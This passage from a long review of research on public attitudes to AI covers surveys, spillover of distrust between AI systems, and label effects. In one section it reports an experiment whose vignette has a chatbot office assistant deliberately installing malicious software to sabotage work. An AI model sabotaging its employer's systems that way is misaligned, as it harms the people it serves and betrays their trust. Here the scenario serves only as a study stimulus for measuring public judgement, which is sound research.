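4. Their dislike extends to useful systems that aren't chatbots.
5. Those systems share nothing with chatbots that would justify the dislike.

Answers to Pew's open question partly support the claim that people think of chatbots when they hear "AI". Chatbots are the most common first thought, but all the answers about generative AI together make up less than half. Gallup's trial interviews support the claim more strongly, but only 48 people took part.

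Whether people realise that AI includes more than chatbots depends on how they are asked. In Pew's quiz, about half to two-thirds could identify each non-chatbot use of AI. But people who know that face recognition is AI may not think of it when a pollster asks how they feel about AI, so forgetting seems to be a bigger problem than ignorance.

Dislike of chatbots doesn't fully explain public distrust of AI. In Pew's February survey, 61% of chatbot users said the tools help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Pew's 2021 figures show that Americans had doubts about AI before ChatGPT existed, though the spread of chatbots may well have caused much of the later rise in concern. Some of the least popular uses in Eriksson and colleagues' study also don't need a generative model. For example, a program that only scores applicants could make hiring decisions without human review.

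The evidence is mixed on whether dislike of AI extends to useful systems. People readily make exceptions when a survey asks about a particular use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, compared with 22% for the creative arts and 19% for the economy. In Gallup's 2024 survey, a majority also expected AI to improve medical diagnosis and treatment, though most people were negative about its effects on jobs and the spread of false information.

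The Swiss data are less reassuring for people who build other kinds of AI. Acceptance fell between Baumann and colleagues' two surveys, even though none of the examples quoted above was a chatbot. The researchers assume that respondents kept the definition in mind. If they did, attitudes to older kinds of AI worsened while chatbots were in the news. But respondents may have read the definition and still thought about ChatGPT. Experiments that change only the word "AI", and not the product, are a better way to find out.

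### Method, product and owner

The remaining premise is that useful systems share nothing relevant with chatbots. Two systems can use the same method, be offered to people as the same kind of product, or have the same owner, and which of these similarities is relevant depends on the objection to AI.

Chatbots and other machine-learning systems all adjust large sets of internal numbers to fit examples. This makes it hard to explain a particular output, and errors and prejudices in the examples can reappear in the results. Many of these systems also need data about people. In Pew's February survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected the opposite. Someone with that worry has good reason to group chatbots, shopping recommendations and face-recognition cameras together, and explaining the differences between them wouldn't address it.

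Chatbots share a design with translation apps, which few people object to. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's chatbots, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. A translation app produces new text, so it is generative AI by any ordinary definition. People use translation apps about as much as chatbots, but these apps rarely come up in arguments about generative AI.

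A chatbot and a weather model are very different products. Ghosh and colleagues trace many harms to the chatbot format. A chatbot typically gives one fluent answer where a search engine would list sources, so the user can't easily see what it left out. It also needs no technical skill, which makes it easy to produce fake images of real people. Neither complaint applies to FourCastNet, a weather model from the chip maker Nvidia and its research partners, which Ghosh and colleagues mention as an example of specialised AI. However, they distinguish general-purpose chatbots from tools for a particular task, which is different from distinguishing generative models from the rest of machine learning.

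Sorting AI systems by owner produces yet another grouping. Google DeepMind makes both AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Gemini, a chatbot, so someone who objects to Google's power has a reason to object to both. That reason wouldn't apply to the machine-learning forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation funded by national governments.

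Several well-known systems fall on the wrong side of the slogan "machine learning good, generative AI bad":

| System | What it produces | Generative? | How people meet it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FourCastNet (Nvidia and partners) | A weather forecast | No | Through forecasters and researchers |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | Many possible forecasts | Yes | Through forecasters and researchers |
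| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs) | Shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind | Yes | As a tool for scientists |
| Drug-design software (Insilico Medicine) | Molecules such as rentosertib | Yes | As a medicine, if regulators approve it |
| Theorem-proving language models | Mathematical proofs | Yes | Mostly through published proofs |
| Face recognition | A possible match for a face | No | Often without choosing to |
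| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Text and images | Yes | In conversation |

Some of the weather and protein models that people often cite as the good kind of AI use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step. FourCastNet learned from past weather records to predict what comes next, and GenCast does a similar job with diffusion, repeating the process many times to show how the coming days might turn out. AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape directly, but AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion.

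Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a clearer counterexample to the claim that only non-generative AI is useful. Insilico Medicine designed the molecule with generative models, and in September 2026 the first patient received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that companies run before asking regulators for approval. The drug may still fail, as many do at that stage.

Models that prove theorems are even harder to separate from chatbots, because both are language models. In October 2026, models from OpenAI, which also makes chatbots, proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

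The proof and the drug differ from a chatbot's answer in how they are checked. A language model can write a false step in a proof as fluently as it can invent a book title, but a proof checker, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, tests every step. Patients in a drug trial don't have to trust the software that proposed the molecule, because the trial measures what the molecule does. Chatbot users usually have to check the answers themselves, and only 51% of the adults in the Searchlight survey knew that chatbots can make things up. The complaint that AI is unreliable is therefore mostly about products that give the public unchecked output, whichever method produced it.

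Some objections to AI apply mainly to generative models. Companies trained image generators on the work of artists who hadn't agreed to it, and the generators now compete with those artists for commissions. Weather models, by contrast, learn from measurements such as air pressure and temperature. Essay cheating with AI, fake photographs and floods of machine-written text also depend on generative models. A person who opposes generative AI for these reasons but accepts weather models is drawing a sensible distinction, though translation apps and drug design might complicate it.

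Years before ChatGPT, critics were already objecting to machine learning in face recognition, programs that score job applicants, and software that ranks social media posts. None of these has to generate anything. Someone who dislikes being watched has no reason to feel better about a camera because it uses "only machine learning."

Whether it is a mistake to lump different kinds of AI together depends on the objection. If a man distrusts an AI weather forecast because chatbots invent court cases, he is making a mistake, since meteorologists compare forecasts with the actual weather every day. If he dislikes both because he thinks a few companies are gaining too much power, his reasoning is sound, though he needs to check whether one of those companies made the forecast. A poll that asks about "AI" records the same answer from him in both cases.

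Defenders of AI also treat different technologies as one, usually by citing the success of one system to defend another. An executive who answers a complaint about chatbots in schools by talking about protein research relies on the shared name as much as the man who distrusts the forecast does. AlphaFold's success is not evidence that a chatbot is good for a twelve-year-old, and people who notice this may become more suspicious of the next medical example they hear.

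## How a judgement of one AI system passes to others

Spillover occurs when people apply their judgement of one AI system to others. For example, a patient may trust her hospital's scan-reading software because a chatbot once explained her blood test well. If bad impressions spread in the same way, every failure would count against systems that had no part in it, and specific complaints could build up into a general dislike of AI. Researchers usually test for spillover by telling people about one system's failure and then asking what they think of another.

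### Failures in public services

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) call the effect "algorithmic transference". *Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. In one of them, 205 Americans read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same work in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

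The effect size was 0.36, meaning the two averages were 0.36 standard deviations apart. If you picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect was almost the same size in a representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. Most of the other studies found effects between 0.3 and 0.65.

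Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more like one another than people are. Their 502 participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work across the country at 5.60 out of 7 on average, and that of people doing the same work at 4.46. Those ratings accounted statistically for most of the gap in expected failures. But participants gave the ratings after predicting the failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction.

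A study of 403 people is more convincing because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. Their expectation that the next algorithm would fail averaged 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who hadn't read this. The lower average was no longer significantly different from the 4.45 for a person.

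This result also helps with a weakness in the design, which is that none of the studies included a group that read about no failure. Participants may therefore have expected algorithms to do worse than people from the start. In several studies Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, but that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have thought that algorithms made most of the mistakes. However, someone who already thinks algorithms are bad at this work has little reason to change her mind on hearing that they differ from one another.

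Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who did badly. Human oversight seemed to help, as the expected failure rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30 when a person would make the final decision in the second state. But the algorithm that had failed in the story had no human oversight, so participants may just have trusted the person.

The practical effect was modest in the representative sample. People who had read about a failed algorithm were less inclined to apply for disability benefits from a state that used one (effect size 0.27), though the average participant in both groups still leaned towards applying. In another study, participants thought a failure was less likely to recur at another company (4.21) than in another algorithm (5.14). This is a little surprising, since companies in the same business often copy each other.

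Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments, they also found that people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors, apparently because people saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. This would explain why people expect the same system to fail again. To expect a different system to fail, they must also think the two systems are alike, so the two explanations probably work together.

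### Wrongdoing by one assistant

An error in a benefit calculation concerns competence, but *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether moral judgements spread too. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who downloaded software onto a company computer. The software was either ordinary software for the job or malicious software that the assistant installed on purpose to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law after someone in authority had told them not to. They also rated chatbot or human assistants in general.

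In the second experiment, 684 people were told the same story about an assistant called Ezal and asked about much broader groups, "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table gives the average ratings of how likely each group is to behave badly, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely).

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
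| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

When one assistant behaved badly, people thought worse of other assistants, whether the one at fault was a chatbot or a person, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general, while the human's sabotage barely changed opinions of humanity. The published figures imply that opinions of AIs in general worsened by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. People also became less likely to think that AIs deserve moral concern, such as being treated with respect.

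Manoli and colleagues call the difference a double standard and write that people judged AIs more harshly, which is true of the change in the ratings but not of their level. Even after reading about a malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general less likely to behave badly than humans in general. Prior experience, rather than a double standard, could also explain why the human ratings didn't move. Everyone has met hundreds of people, good and bad, so one more dishonest assistant adds almost nothing to what they know. Most people have much less experience of AI, as Manoli and colleagues point out. A fairer comparison would be with another broad group that participants knew little about. The first experiment is closer to that, because it compared two kinds of assistant, and it found no double standard.

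There is fairly good evidence that one AI's wrongdoing can lower people's opinion of AI as a whole, but weaker evidence that people are being unfair to AI. Few office workers have encountered anything like the scenario, in which a chatbot sabotages a computer to get out of work. The researchers excluded about 18% of the people they recruited in each experiment, mostly because they couldn't correctly say whether the assistant was an AI or a person. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading the story, when its influence was presumably strongest.

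### From one task to an unrelated one

In the public-service studies, the second algorithm did the same kind of work as the one that had failed. Spillover can explain distrust of AI in general only if it also occurs between systems that do different kinds of work, for example if a chatbot's invented court case makes people distrust software that reads X-rays.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested spillover between unrelated algorithms by having participants use several of them for different prediction tasks, such as forecasting and classification. After one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use the others, according to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Richardson and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.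 Because it is a short conference paper, it deserves less weight than Longoni and colleagues' 13 studies, but it comes closer to testing the kind of spillover that could produce a general attitude.

Biswas and colleagues studied a related problem, in which one assistant does several jobs. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to find grammar mistakes, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the jobs. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right. For every 10 points higher an estimate was at the end of one job, the estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher on average.

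Some of this pattern could come from optimists who give high estimates for every job. But the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier job also predicted people's expectations for the next one, so what people had seen evidently mattered too. Accuracy no longer predicted expectations when the analysis included the estimates people had formed. Biswas and colleagues consider the carry-over irrational because the jobs were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time, and a product that gets seven out of ten grammar questions wrong may well be badly made in other ways.

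Their other main finding was that people changed their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Such small changes are harder to defend as good sense, and they mean that someone who brings a bad impression from one job to another will need many correct answers to lose it.

Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people infer too much from AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. A person who can't count the letters in a short word would probably struggle to summarise a contract, but a chatbot that miscounts them may summarise the contract well, because what is easy for people isn't always easy for software.

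### The Swiss survey before and after ChatGPT

These experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. The two Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, from before and after ChatGPT's release, are better evidence of whether spillover could change opinion across a whole country. For both, a survey company set quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers to match the population on traits including education and politics.

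Respondents in both surveys said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. The table combines the answers for all seven.

| Answer | Early 2022 % | Summer 2023 % |
| --- | --- | --- |
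| Not acceptable at all | 23.9 | 30.1 |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| Neutral | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Don't know | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The share of answers expressing the strongest objection rose by about six points (Baumann and colleagues' summary gives the first figure as 23%). The milder objection became slightly less common, so the total share of unfavourable answers rose by only five points, from 47% to 52%.

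Even so, two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured people and AI making the decision together, down from 72%. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

People judged software for loans and diagnoses more severely in the second survey, although the questions had not changed. This is what one would expect if a dislike of generative AI had spread to other systems. None of the seven decisions in the surveys needs a generative model, and the surveys defined AI broadly. But generative AI had become famous between the two surveys, and by the summer of 2023, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

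Everyone in Switzerland lived through ChatGPT's release, so there was no comparison group to rule out other causes. Much of the extra news about AI may have concerned chatbots, but some may have covered older systems too. A reader who learned that hiring software was biased and then objected to it would be judging that software directly, rather than extending a judgement of chatbots to it.

The definition also leaves room for doubt, because it covered AI systems "in use today and their obvious further developments". That excluded ChatGPT in early 2022, before it existed, but arguably included it in 2023. A respondent who followed the definition carefully in 2023 could have pictured a bank asking a chatbot whether to grant a loan, and an objection to that would be an opinion about generative AI in banking.

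An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could have some people read about a chatbot's mistake and others read a story unrelated to AI, then ask both groups about loan-scoring software that can't converse. If the first group was more hostile to the software, the chatbot's mistake must have been the reason.

### When generalising is reasonable

Judging one thing by another is often sensible. A diner who gets food poisoning at one branch of a restaurant chain has good reason to avoid the other branches, which may share its suppliers, but less reason to avoid every restaurant in town. Similarly, how far a judgement of one AI system should extend to another depends on what the two have in common.

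Suppose that two systems each have a 20% chance of being unreliable. With probability s they share whatever makes a system reliable or unreliable, so that either both are unreliable or neither is. Otherwise they have nothing relevant in common, and the second system's chance stays at 20% whatever happens to the first. After the first proves unreliable, the chance that the second is unreliable too is:

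s + (1 − s) × 0.2

If the first system proves reliable instead, the chance that the second is unreliable falls to (1 − s) × 0.2.

| Chance that they share the trait (s) | Second unreliable, if the first was unreliable % | Second unreliable, if the first was reliable % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 4 |

If s is 0.1, a failure of the first system should make someone only slightly more wary of the second, but if s is 0.8, they should expect the second to fail too. Two people who hear the same news about a chatbot can therefore reasonably reach very different conclusions about another product if they disagree about how much it has in common with the chatbot.

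For two chatbots, s may be high. Many companies build their products on the same few language models, so a defect in one model can reappear in every product built on it. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* reports on a comparison of more than 350 AI models. When models got a question wrong, they agreed on the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Replacing the 20% in the formula with 33% and setting the result to 60% gives an s of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because the comparison measured which wrong answers models choose, not how often they are wrong. Still, it suggests that a person who catches one chatbot in a mistake should be warier of the next. She learns little from that mistake about a weather model, which learns from different data.

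Some people have especially good reason to generalise. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes research by Connor Toups and colleagues, who found that some users get bad results from every model on the market. If all voice assistants used the same algorithm and it couldn't recognise one user's speech, that user would be right to give up on all of them after trying one, even if they worked well for her neighbours. Similarly, a job applicant could be rejected by every employer in town if they all used similar screening software.

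The value of s also depends on the complaint, since a shared owner matters more to someone worried about her data than to someone worried about invented facts.

By this standard, the participants in the public-service studies look fairly reasonable. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, since agencies buy them from various contractors or build their own. Participants had no way of knowing this. When the researchers told them, they lowered their expectations of failure, as they should under the formula.

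The formula can also be used to check whether people are consistent. Anyone who treats a chatbot's failure as strong evidence against medical AI is assuming a high s, and should then treat a chatbot's success as strong evidence in its favour. Few critics of AI would accept this, just as few defenders would accept a chatbot's failure as strong evidence against medical AI. Manoli and colleagues didn't include an assistant that behaved unusually well, so their experiments can't show whether people's moral judgements are consistent in this way.

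News coverage undermines the arithmetic's assumption that people learn about the first system whether or not it works. Journalists have far more reason to cover a benefits algorithm that cuts a disabled woman's care than one that gets the hours right. If 1,000 unrelated systems each had a 20% chance of being unreliable, about 200 would be unreliable, enough for a new story of failure every week for almost four years. A reader who took each story as fresh evidence about the other systems would become steadily more suspicious, even though the share of unreliable systems had not changed.

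## What the word "AI" does to the judgement of a product or finding

The label effect is the change in how people judge something when someone calls it "AI" and nothing else about it changes. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to read a description with or without the word. The two groups should start out with similar opinions of the product and of AI, so if the group that saw the word likes the product less, the word is very likely the reason.

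Few experiments change only whether the word "AI" appears. Some replace it with another name instead of leaving it out, and others add a sentence about how the system works, so the results depend partly on what the comparison group read.

### Different names for the same software

Markus Langer and colleagues produced some of the first evidence in two experiments, with 397 and 622 people. They called decision-making software by different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it, but the effect on their judgement depended on the task. Of ten common names, "artificial intelligence" suggested the most complexity.

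Differences in naming could explain some contradictory results. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) compares two earlier studies of software that screens job applicants. People preferred a human manager in the study that called the software an "algorithm", but preferred the software in the study that called it "AI".

Candrian and Scherer then ran their own experiments on how people judge a system after it makes a mistake. In one, 286 people predicted students' first-year grades over 12 rounds, with a computer forecast to help them. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but half thought they came from an "algorithmic" system and half from an "AI" system. The first five forecasts were almost perfect and the sixth was off by more than 20%. Afterwards, people's average confidence in the forecasts was 67 out of 100 for the "AI" system and 57 for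 the "algorithmic" one. When another 657 people predicted the prices of shares and cryptocurrencies, the figures were 67 and 63. Participants had also read that the algorithmic system followed fixed rules and that the AI system learned from data, so the name alone may not explain the higher confidence in the "AI" system.

"Chatbot" seems to be a worse name than "algorithm", at least for software that gives advice. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, first asked 115 people which source of advice they would prefer, then tested how far 568 others followed advice under different names. They used a standard measure called the weight of advice:

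weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move towards it from their first guess. If a woman guesses that a share will be worth $100, sees advice of $140 and settles on $110, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", both on tasks with an objective answer, such as predicting share prices, and on subjective ones, such as judging romantic attraction. Americans most often think of chatbots when they hear "AI", so some of the resistance to AI advice may be resistance to taking advice from a chatbot. That can be sensible, because a program built for conversation is an odd choice for forecasting share prices.

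### Products for sale

The best-known experiments on the "AI" label are about shopping. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu ran six of them, with more than 1,000 American adults in total. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, one experiment used two descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers found the same effect in all eight categories of products and services they tested, and it was stronger for purchases that make people nervous, such as medical devices and financial services.

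Cicek and colleagues think the word works by lowering emotional trust, which roughly means feeling comfortable relying on something. People who saw the term reported less such trust, and the difference accounted statistically for their lower interest in buying. But someone who has lost interest in a television for another reason, such as its likely price, may also say that she trusts it less.

Rogelberg (2024), in *‘Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?’*, quotes Gursoy as saying that the researchers compared "AI" with "high tech", so they may not always have compared a product with the word "AI" to the same product without it. "High tech" is a compliment, so some of the gap could come from people liking that phrase. Gursoy's coffee maker question also suggests that shoppers who can't see what AI would do for their coffee may expect to pay extra for a feature they don't need, which has little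 to do with trust.

The word can also help. *Exploring the influence of ‘artificial intelligence’ mentions in advertising and persuasion knowledge*, by Pierre, Wang and Zambrano Rodriguez, reports two experiments with opposite effects on people's interest in buying. In the first, 303 people saw an advertisement for an invented brand. Mentioning AI made the advertisement seem more manipulative and reduced their interest. In the second, with 306 people, mentioning AI increased interest. Pierre and colleagues suggest that well-known brands can benefit from the word, which is plausible, but comparing two separate experiments can't establish that the brand made the difference.

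People also expect more from products called AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) takes its title from the practice of calling ordinary software AI to make it more attractive. It describes a placebo experiment based on Fitts' law, a formula for how quickly people can point at a target. The AI label raised the performance people expected but not the performance they achieved. Candrian and Scherer cite a finding that companies identified with AI raise 15 to 50% more in a funding round than other technology start-ups, though the two groups may differ in other ways. So a company could have good reason to use the word with investors even if it puts some shoppers off.

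### News, health information and stories

Experiments on writing can hold the product constant more easily, because everyone reads the same text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 headlines to 1,976 Americans, who rated either how accurate each one was or how likely they would be to share it. Half of the headlines were true. People wrote half of them, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the same articles.

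Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its rating by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.56 points for the label "False". The drop was about the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether AI or a person had written it. People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written versions.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Participants' trust averaged 3.80 when the text was labelled as coming from a human professional and 3.67 when it was labelled as coming from AI. But they trusted AI-written text more than human-written text, whichever label they saw. Trust differed by about 0.24 points between the actual sources, more than it did between the labels.

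British readers reacted to the label too. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 adults, so it is better evidence about the general public than most of the other studies. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers thought the article less accurate and were less interested in learning about the policy, but they were just as likely to support it and no more worried about misinformation in online news. Because the label named ChatGPT, some readers may have been reacting to that product rather than to AI.

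For fiction, the results are mixed. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants compared passages by how well they matched a literary style. They chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no clear penalty for crediting a story to AI. In that study, 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's language model Claude. On a seven-point scale, stories credited to "J. Taylor" averaged 4.72, those credited to Claude 4.52, and those with no author named 4.37.

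The table shows each effect as a percentage of its rating scale's full range. The news experiments compare the AI label with no label, Todasco and Cesare's figure compares it with a human author, and Candrian and Scherer's compares it with "algorithmic".

| What people rated | Change with "AI" (% of scale) | Statistically significant? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines, US | −3.4 | Yes | Altay and Gilardi |
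| Headlines, US and UK | −2.2 | Yes | Altay and Gilardi |
| Accuracy of an article | −4.1 | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| Interest in the policy it described | −3.2 | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| Support for that policy | −0.6 | No | Wang and colleagues |
| Short stories | −3.3 | No | Todasco and Cesare |
| Grade forecasts, after an error | +10.0 | Yes | Candrian and Scherer |
| Price forecasts, after an error | +4.4 | Yes | Candrian and Scherer |

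The penalties for writing labelled as AI are small, at about 2 to 4% of the scale. The penalty for short stories was about the same size as the others, but the study's 254 participants were too few to distinguish an effect that small from chance. The study therefore doesn't prove that fiction readers are indifferent to the label, especially as the stories with no named author did worst.

The penalty can also depend on what else people see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Altay and Gilardi cite a study in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when people saw only one kind of label,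 and by 3.6 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Readers may therefore pay less attention to AI labels if most writing eventually carries them.

Resistance to AI in experiments seems to have weakened over time, especially after 2022, and people's judgement of AI's usefulness is now almost neutral. *Not all AI is created equal*, from the Spanish business school Esade, summarises the analysis behind these findings, which covers 440 experiments with more than 76,000 people and which Esade's Ana Valenzuela wrote with Meike Zehnle and Christian Hildebrand. "Robot" was the worst label by a wide margin. The decline in resistance may not conflict with polls in which Americans became more worried about AI, because participants in the experiments mostly judged particular products and services, not AI's effect on the country.

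### AI discoveries and other discoveries

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how people react to scientific advances with and without AI. In the study, 1,491 people from a representative American panel read three short texts, about language, medicine and relationships. One group read about advances in AI and the other about advances that didn't involve it. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance and said whether they understood it, thought it could benefit humanity, and felt afraid or excited.

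| Topic | AI text | Non-AI text | Trust gap (standard deviations) | Share explained by the other ratings % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 | 46 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, not yet tested in people | 0.23 | 90 |
| Relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The role of brain chemicals in romantic love | 1.22 | 64 |

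People trusted the AI advance less on every topic, but the texts differed in much more than the word "AI". Someone could trust research on brain chemistry more than a chatbot girlfriend for reasons unrelated to the label. The medical texts are the fairest comparison, because both describe a new way to fight cancer, and they produced by far the smallest gap in trust. The closer match between those texts could partly explain the smaller gap, so it isn't clear evidence that people make an exception for medicine.

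Even the medical gap came almost entirely from women, who trusted the AI advance about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other one, compared with 0.03 among men. Both texts were about cancers that affect women, so women may have had more reason to be careful about which they trusted.

The reasons for the gap also varied. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, the researchers' own summary, says that fear mattered most for language, while in medicine people were mainly less excited about the AI advance. Participants gave all these ratings together, as with emotional trust in the shopping experiments, so the figures can't show which reaction came first.

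### Why the label matters

People may react to the label "AI" because they have a bad feeling about it that carries over to whatever it describes. They may instead treat the label as information about how a thing was made, such as whether an editor checked it. Or they may conclude that nobody put much effort into it.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the label works by triggering a bad feeling, it should hurt judgements of almost everything, especially among people who already dislike AI, and explaining what the AI did should make little difference. If people use the label to draw conclusions about how something was made, a reassuring explanation should remove the penalty, and the label could even help. If people are judging effort, the label should hurt stories and paintings most and televisions hardly at all, since few people choose a television for the hours that went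 into it.

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, is the most direct test. All the AI headlines were labelled "AI-generated", but some participants also read a definition of the label. One definition said that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. Another said that AI had written a first draft from sources the journalist provided. The label had no detectable effect with either definition. When the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point fall with no definition. People evidently assume that "AI-generated" means nobody was supervising, and rate the headline lower for that reason. Dislike of the word alone can't explain these results, because the label was the same in every case.

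The forecasting experiments support the same explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the error 1.1 points more likely to happen again if the system was called "algorithmic" than if it was called "AI". The "AI" label helped because participants had read that the AI system learned, and they apparently expected it to learn from its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found something similar by accident. They told half of their participants beforehand that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news organisations had begun to use it. They expected this introduction to make the label more damaging, but their figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among people who had read it, compared with 0.24 among those who hadn't. If AI simply gave people a bad feeling, reminding them of it shouldn't have weakened the label's effect. But the introduction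 changed that effect on only one of four outcomes, and in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Perceived effort seems less important than one might expect. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude, yet the ratings hardly differed. Within each group, though, people who thought the story had taken longer enjoyed it more. Signs of effort may make a story more enjoyable, or people who enjoy a story may assume that someone worked hard on it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people shown unlabelled pictures tend to credit the ones they like to human artists, whoever made them, and here too it isn't clear whether the liking or the belief comes first. Effort may still matter for work that people value as a personal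 achievement, and AI labels do lower ratings of visual art and poetry, but effort can't explain why shoppers avoid an AI television.

There is also evidence that feelings about AI matter. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with more positive attitudes to AI were much more willing to recommend the story credited to Claude, while attitudes made less difference for the story credited to J. Taylor. People with negative attitudes preferred the "human" story, but enthusiasts did not. The average penalty can therefore be close to zero even if people who dislike AI apply a real one. This pattern would be expected if general attitudes affect the judgement of particular products, though people who dislike AI may also think it writes less well.

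The evidence that the label works through beliefs about how something was made is strongest for news and forecasts, where researchers changed those beliefs and the label's effect changed too. The evidence that it works through a bad feeling is strongest for shop products, but it is weaker than the evidence about beliefs because it rests on what shoppers said about their own trust. A shopper who reads only that a coffee maker has AI must guess what the AI does. If she imagines that it records her conversations, telling her that it only adjusts the water temperature might change her mind. If she still didn't want the coffee maker but would happily buy the same machine without the word "AI", a bad feeling would be the better explanation.

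## Opposition to AI as a moral conviction

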